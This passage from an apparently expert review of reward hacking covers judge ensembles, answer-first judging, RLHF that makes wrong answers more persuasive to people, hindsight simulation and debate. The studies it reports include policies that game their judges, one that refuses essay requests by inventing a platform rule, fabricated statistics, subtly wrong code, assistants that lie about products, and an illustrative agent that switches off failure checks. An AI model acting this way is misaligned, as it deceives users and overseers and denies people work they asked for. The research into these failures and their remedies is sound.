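- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores times a chosen weight.

Suppose all five models score a sound answer 2.5. Four of them score a flawed answer 2, and the fifth scores it 7. The flawed answer wins on the mean, 3 to 2.5. Its score falls to 2 under the worst-case rule, and to 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 under a disagreement penalty that subtracts 0.5 times the variance, so the sound answer wins under both rules. But if all five models score the flawed answer 7, it wins under every rule.

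The panels beat the average single model by about 30% in best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is roughly how often human raters disagree. With these noisy labels, selecting by the mean still eventually lowered true quality, but the two cautious rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented reward hacking only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

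These five models came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether shared pretraining mattered. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times to build panels with and without shared pretraining. In one test, a larger reward model compared selected summaries of Reddit posts with the starting model's summaries. The selected summary won 90% of the time when chosen by a panel from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when chosen by a panel from the same run and 85.3% when chosen by a single model.

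To see why shared pretraining mattered, the team took the answers that one reward model ranked highest and had the others score them. Models from the same pretraining run overrated them too, while models from other runs gave them much lower scores. All the models had been about equally accurate on ordinary preference data, so a standard accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The preference data don't determine how to score unfamiliar answers, and models with the same pretraining tend to score them in the same way.

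Judges from different pretraining runs still weren't fully independent. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, but after training against a panel, about half of the policy's answers were. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the panel rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles show uncertainty well in borderline cases but can be unanimously wrong about answers far from their training data, and optimisation pushes a policy towards such answers.

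*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models, which is some indirect evidence that separate fine-tuning hadn't made the three models very independent.

### How much a larger panel can help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for what averaging can remove. If J judges each have an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

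σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As a panel grows, the trained policy approaches the best achievable one if the judges' errors average out, but if the judges share a bias, it approaches the policy that bias favors most.

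Choosing from more answers also undoes some of the benefit. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the bound on how much a panel overrates the best-scoring of K answers grows with √(v log K), where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If a panel's v is half that of a single judge, the panel has the same bound with 100 answers as the judge has with 10.

Measuring disagreement between judges can't detect an error they all share. If every judge scores one answer 2 points above another, the first may be better or they may all be overrating it, and the scores are the same either way. A penalty for disagreement therefore has no effect on shared errors. Detecting them takes outside evidence. Comparing the panel with one stronger judge isn't enough, because that judge's own random errors will look like errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside checks of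 different kinds, such as an exact test and a judge that isn't on the panel.

Judges from different companies also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did little or no better than its best member. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.44 makes nine judges worth only two independent ones. The judges' errors were correlated even though no policy in the test had been trained to exploit them.

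### Panels used as a training reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as it did when trained with the true answers. After much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

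The team then averaged the rewards from four judges, the model itself and three from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the judge the true answer to just 1% of the problems helped more than adding three judges and largely prevented the collapse. So few answers may be enough partly because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward, while a judge that has seen the true answer and puts the probability at 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9.

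The judges on a panel can also share a mistaken doubt. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), researchers trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if it rated the answer at least 98% likely to be right. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer.

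The training questions included twelve capitals of former states that the model Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on questions it hadn't trained on, about former capitals it could name before, and it refused to name 98% of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% correctly, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

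A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on its votes refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall abstention rate revealed the loss. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused questions about 5% of the former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A panel can therefore look accurate on average and still teach a bad general rule through a few errors that its judges share.

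### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou measured how many wrong answers a policy could learn to get a panel to accept. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and judged them itself. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested the policy on 1,319 new problems, using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge had access to. The policy had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

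Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had caused the gap to widen. The tricks were harder to spot than in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the solver impersonated the judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average and were neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

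Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. These figures are from the run in which the panel held up best.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The unanimous panel was much stricter than the policy's own judge but barely stricter than Llama alone. Over three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers on average after training. In the run shown, it accepted only about 64% of correct answers after training, so its verdict was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy had never trained against Llama or Gemma, but learning to convince itself also made its mistakes more convincing to them, as the theory of shared plausibility predicts.

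Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73% in three runs measured on 128 problems, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which played no part in this training, rose from 56% to 85%. An answer that three different judges accept is presumably more likely to be accepted by a fourth.

### Making the judge commit to an answer

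Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if it was unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which stayed visible throughout. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, which is about one answer because this test used 128 problems. When the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers on the full test set and 97% of correct answers.

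The judge could solve 93% of the problems alone, but it had earlier accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above the 7% maximum for a judge that answers first. It therefore hadn't been working independently as instructed. A Llama judge also improved when it had to answer first, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers.

Zhou also used the answer-first verdict as the training reward, in the version where the judge never saw the policy's answer. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same problems rose from 65% to 89%. This stopped training from rewarding convincing mistakes, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed.

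The setting favoured the remedy. The judge and the policy were the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%, presumably because only the judge had room to reason. In practice, developers would often want to train a policy that is at least as capable as its judge.

### Where the effect shrinks

Both the problem and the remedy's effect were smaller in other settings, where the policy was usually right and so had few wrong answers to disguise. When Zhou let the policies reason before answering, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy already scored 89%, training produced no reward hacking.

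Chance also affected the results. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the share of answers accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. With an answer-first judge, none of the three runs tested showed inflation, but one of those had shown none with the ordinary judge either.

On programming problems, answering first helped only judges that could solve the problems. Zhou had each judge pick the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share that passed hidden tests. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The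 answer-first bound doesn't cover programs, so even a capable judge could accept wrong ones.

Yue and Vance tested a judge with no advantage over the policy. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its samples had agreed on before training, or for abstaining where those samples disagreed. Training therefore couldn't influence the reference answer. On new questions, this worked almost as well as an answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the models refused only about a tenth of the former capitals. However, the task was mainly to learn when to abstain, and the models learned few new facts even from the answer key, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn mathematics from its own majority vote.

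### Judges that reason before scoring

Essays and advice have no single correct answer that a judge could write down first, but the judge can still reason before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions, using the large model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate its reasoning. The team then trained three policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

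The policies earned almost the highest possible score from the judges that trained them, whether or not those judges reasoned. But the large model rated policies trained by reasoning judges very differently from policies trained by judges that didn't reason. In the table, agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the large model before policy training | Large model's scores for the trained policies |
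|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the large model's scoring guide | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitates the large model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitates the large model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the large model on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would learn to exploit it in training. The 14B judge with a scoring guide agreed with the large model more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but policies still learned to exploit the 14B judge. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to policies that the large model rated higher than those trained with judges that wrote about 200 or 43.

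Liu and colleagues then read the answers of the most successful policy, which they had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. In the example they printed, the large model began its reasoning by accepting the invented rule, then gave the refusal a 9. Rewriting the large model's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

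The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder questions. A policy trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers used different tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions.

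Reasoning judges solved the problem according to the measure the team had chosen in advance, and only reading the answers showed that the problem remained. The smaller judges had apparently imitated the large model so closely that they reproduced its weakness. A judge that reasons after seeing an answer also lacks the protection of answering first, because it can take its premises from the answer, as the large model did with the invented rule.

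### Refreshing the judge

Another approach is to expect the policy to learn to exploit the judge, and to correct the judge when it does. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. Each judge started as a copy of the model it judged. A stronger Claude Opus model stood in for the human expert, giving detailed written feedback and a score.

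In one version, the expert scored about 100 new answers after every 50 steps of policy training. If the scores had clearly fallen, training stopped, and the judge received new instructions that used the expert's latest feedback. Another version fine-tuned the judge on new feedback every few hundred steps, whether or not scores had fallen.

Ye and Benton compared each result with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved and how much less expert feedback it needed.

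| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions for the judge | up to 35%, with 50 times less feedback | up to 35%, with 30 times less |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times less | 100%, with a smaller saving |

New instructions helped the weaker judge, but almost all the benefit came from the first update. For Haiku, new instructions worked no better than keeping the original ones and stopping training before the expert's scores fell. Ye and Benton also found that the damage was hard to undo once a policy had learned to exploit its judge, which is a reason to update the instructions early.

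The expert's written feedback mattered more than its scores. A judge fine-tuned only on the scores briefly agreed with the expert again after each update, but became exploitable within 200 steps. A judge fine-tuned only on the written feedback did as well as one fine-tuned on both. This is convenient for human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to rate it consistently out of 100.

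Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They used an AI as the expert, and its scores also measured success. New feedback can correct only the faults that the expert notices, and a trick that fooled the expert would have counted as improvement, as the invented rules did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and judge that keep adapting to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

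## Studies in which people are the judges

Most of the judges in the experiments so far were AI models, including Ye and Benton's "human expert". Such experiments can show that a policy learned to raise the judge's verdict, but only studies with human judges measure what happens to a person's beliefs. Human studies are harder to run at scale. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, needed 150 hours of human evaluation to test models on 250 questions in each of two tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges. Training a policy takes far more ratings than people can supply, so in these studies people mostly tested finished systems, while reward models, simple tests or simulated users provided the scores during training.

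### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In a 2025 conference paper, Wen and colleagues asked whether a standard RLHF procedure makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. No participant knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

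For the reading task, the team trained one model against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the team gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

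| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The last row covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the model failing on different questions. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

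Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, though they worked no less hard. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the true answers instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

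### The persuasive habits

Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. Both models defended the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. The original model made general remarks about costs, while the trained model fabricated statistics about the benefits to the British and Australian economies and formatted them as quotations. An evaluator agreed with the trained model and cited the statistics as the reason.

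The trained model also picked real quotations selectively, and its arguments were more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted the judges to its errors.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Yet it passed every test the evaluator tried, while the original model's program failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

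Wen and colleagues also tried using a probe of the model's internal activity as a detector. In earlier research, a similar probe had separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed ones. Their probe did little better than guessing on a model whose training had unintentionally taught it to mislead.

### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, and the policy received only the first 480 or so tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to check, they found that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Because the policy usually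 couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the policy could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, so the reward hacking was gone. In another run they kept the newer model and the new instructions but restored the original flaws, hiding the passage from the reward model and giving the policy only a much shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depends on the model or instructions as well as on the missing text.

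This appears to be the only replication attempt. It covers one of the three settings, and nobody repeated the human evaluations. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens. They suspect that this encouraged dense code but did not test the idea.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That seems a fair defence of the reward model, since a hurried person can't read every source. It is a weaker defence of hiding the passage from the policy, which a developer would normally want to avoid. The critics' claim that the policy couldn't learn to be right is probably too strong, because accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers, presumably with the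 same shortened passages.

Most of this criticism does not undermine the human results. The evaluators did have the passage, and the trained model's wrong answers did convince them more often. The study is good evidence of how persuasive text affects people in a hurry, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary training produces such text. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more generally that many studies of deception and flattery by AI models need stronger evidence before anyone bases safety decisions on them.

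### Why ratings on the spot reward rosy forecasts

The readers in Wen and colleagues' study could in principle have found the right answer in the passage. Someone rating advice can't look up the answer, because the relevant facts haven't happened yet. This is why Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants, described earlier, learned to mislead customers. The remedy, hindsight feedback, changes when the customer gives the rating.

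Let a be what the customer decides to do after the conversation, s the facts that determine how the decision turns out, and U(s, a) its value to the customer. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

on the spot: the sum over s of b(s given the conversation) × U(s, a)

in hindsight: the sum over s of P(s) × U(s, a)

Here b is the customer's belief, and P is the probability given by a world model, a separate predictor of what would happen. The assistant's words can change b, so an optimistic forecast raises the first rating even if the facts are bad. They can't change P, but they can still change the second rating by changing a. This is desirable because good advice leads to better decisions.

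In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with an 8K screen. Options A and C both have one, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unknown. Liang and colleagues define the true utility of a suitable purchase as the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying C is worth 1 and buying A about 0.77. Buying nothing is worth 0, and an unsuitable purchase is worth −1. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had an 8K screen. A customer who believes this expects to save $428 compared with C and will probably rate the conversation highly, before the television arrives and the loss becomes apparent.

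### Showing the consequences before the rating

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them:

1. A customer, played by a language model, talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy.
2. A world model, also a language model, simulates the result, such as whether the television has the required screen. To keep it independent of what the assistant said, designers can leave the conversation out of its instructions.
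3. The customer learns the result and only then gives feedback, usually by choosing between two stores' assistants.

In most of the experiments, the customer learned only some of the information, a setup that Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. The table shows average results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant in the simulated shop, on scales from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
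|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, with a 70-billion-parameter world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row matters in practice because developers of the most capable systems won't have a stronger model to simulate consequences with. The pattern was similar for assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. An assistant trained with hindsight only in the shop also invented fewer facts on unrelated tests. It scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for one trained on immediate ratings.

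Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the assistants about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
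|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying because people gave both assistants similar satisfaction ratings at the end of the conversation. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

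The participants shopped in a mock store for about five minutes, with an easily checked requirement that someone else had chosen. They also tested the assistants without having trained them. To check whether the simulated customers were realistic, Liang and colleagues compared them with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few, and the majority's choice doesn't show how much the 30 individuals differed.

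### What the proof covers

Liang and colleagues also prove that a judge who sees enough of the consequences will rate almost like one who sees all of them. Suppose rewards at each step lie between r_min and r_max, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the judge sees N further steps. What the judge hasn't seen can change the comparison between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

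If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this is 9 for a judge who sees no further steps, 1.1 for one who sees 20 and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The proof assumes that the judge's chance of preferring one course over another depends on the difference in their total reward, by the same formula that reward models use.

This limits the error from stopping early, but not deception. Protection against deception comes from the world model's independence, which requires that it not take the assistant's claims as facts. The world model's mistakes are tolerable because the assistant can't make them worse, but the assistant can still learn to exploit them. For example, if the world model always assumed that a television of unknown resolution had an 8K screen, recommending such televisions would always earn a good rating.

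The judge also remembers the conversation, so charm may still raise the rating a little. The judge must also learn the facts that matter. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more. A buyer who paid $1,860 for option A would have learned that it had the right screen, but not that option C was cheaper. The problems that Lang and colleagues proved for judges with partial views still apply when the consequences are only partly visible.

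### Hindsight or approval in advance

Approval in advance, as in MONA, asks the judge to rate an action by its expected consequences before they happen. Suppose an AI system manages a company's backups and can choose among three plans. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Plan | Backups that work | Backups that appear to work | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the familiar tool and check every copy | 95% | 95% | 0.9 |
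| Switch off the checks that report failures | 60% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Move to a better tool that the judge doesn't know | 99% | 99% | 0.5 |

A judge who rates the results in hindsight will reward switching off the checks. Rating the plans in advance prevents this, but the judge will then also turn down the better tool, which they would have recognised in hindsight because they would have compared the two honest plans correctly. This trade-off is behind Farquhar and colleagues' warning that approval based on outcomes restores the incentive MONA removes.

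The shopping assistant could only talk, so it had no equivalent of switching off the checks. Nothing it said could change a television's resolution. Judging in hindsight therefore suits advice that someone else acts on, when the consequences appear fairly soon and the adviser doesn't control the record of them. Good candidates include recommendations, forecasts, and diagnoses that a later test will confirm. Approval in advance would be a poor substitute in these cases, because it relies on a forecast that the adviser can skew.

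Approval in advance suits systems that act autonomously over many steps, especially if they can alter the evidence of the outcome and a hidden failure would do serious harm. It suits actions such as changing access rights, deleting data and moving money. The drawback, as with Move 37, is the loss of good plans that look strange to the judge.

Some tasks suit neither method. For example, a research programme may take years to produce results, and the judge may be unable to evaluate its plan. Simulation could shorten the wait, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages. A designer could also show the judge simulated consequences before asking for approval, but then Farquhar and colleagues' cautions about simulated outcomes would apply.

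### Debates before human judges

An opponent may help the judge when neither foresight nor hindsight settles a question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters who had read a passage argued for different answers before a judge who couldn't read it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. With people as debaters and advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. With AI models, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate gave no advantage. This may be because the AI debaters were worse than the human ones at answering their opponents' arguments, as rated by the judges.

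Better debaters seem to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used debaters who had read a text hidden from the judge. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Short debates in an earlier study had not helped.

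The judges in these experiments had little reason to care which answer was right, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed 121 factual claims. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with scientific sources to cite, and judges could question them. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with advisers, each lasting about 11 minutes.

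The 2026 study used Claude Opus 4.5 to debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges knew less about the subject, but the study hid no text from them. Each judge read one debate, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

| Study | Debaters | Right after a debate | Right after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
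| Michael and colleagues | AI | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | AI | 57.6% | 48.8% |

A ten-point gain in the judge's accuracy can nearly double the training reward for being right. If the judge of a debate is right with probability q, the debater with the true answer wins with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, so being right raises the chance of winning by 2q − 1. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, this advantage was about 40 points. Their figures for single advisers imply that an adviser who was right convinced the judge 84% of the time and one who was wrong 63% of the time, an advantage of only 21 points. A lone adviser in the 2026 study would have had no advantage from being right.

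A single adviser could also easily mislead judges. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage in final accuracy was smaller, at 4.7 points, and could have been due to chance.

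Debate also made people's confidence more trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After hearing one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%".

The 2026 result is less certain. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the group with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The study is more informative about how to use the verdicts. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate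 afterwards did not help. Keeping only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%, but it meant discarding many of them.

AI judges did not benefit as reliably as people did. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to fall from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Results with AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to a debate.

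Neither of the two most recent studies trained its AI debaters on the human verdicts. The debaters were instructed to argue for an assigned side. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to overwhelm an AI judge with long objections only after training had rewarded it for winning. Nobody has shown whether people would resist a debater trained against them for as long.

### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

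All these methods treat a person's verdict as fairly stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a technique from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, as they would in ordinary RLHF, and explained some of their choices. On four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice.

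The 50 participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them noticed none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

It would be too strong to conclude that 91% of ratings are meaningless. Wu sorted the explanations by the answer they seemed to describe:

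| What the explanation described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer the person had rejected | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |

About a third of the explanations still fitted the original choice, so those participants remembered something of it. The page showed one answer at a time, which made the swap harder to notice than on a site that shows both together. Most importantly, Wu didn't ask people to judge the same pair again later, so the study doesn't measure how often they would change their minds. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of instability.

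How much this matters depends on what causes the instability. If a share e of verdicts flips at random, the advantage of a better answer is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the 40-point advantage in Rahman and colleagues' debates would fall to 32 points, and collecting more verdicts would make up for the loss. Random flips slow training but don't favour persuasion. Flips that depend on how an answer is written are far more dangerous, because a policy can learn to cause them.

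Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual measure of accuracy by only 0.9 points, too little for most developers to notice. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the labels of close comparisons did much more damage. Reversing 30% of the small model's training labels changed its preferences on 40% of test pairs when the reversals were on the closest comparisons, and on 23% when they were on the clearest.

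Some of the methods above often require judges to make close comparisons. A judge who approves plans in advance may have to choose between two that both seem sensible, and a good debate makes both sides sound plausible. This is probably less of a problem for hindsight feedback when the judge is checking a plain fact, such as whether a television has the right screen, though a general satisfaction rating could still drift.

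Asking people to explain their ratings may help less than it seems. Ye and Benton found that written feedback kept a judge more accurate than scores did, but an AI wrote that feedback. People can fluently explain in writing a choice they never made, so a developer who trains on human explanations may be training on reasons that had nothing to do with the rating.

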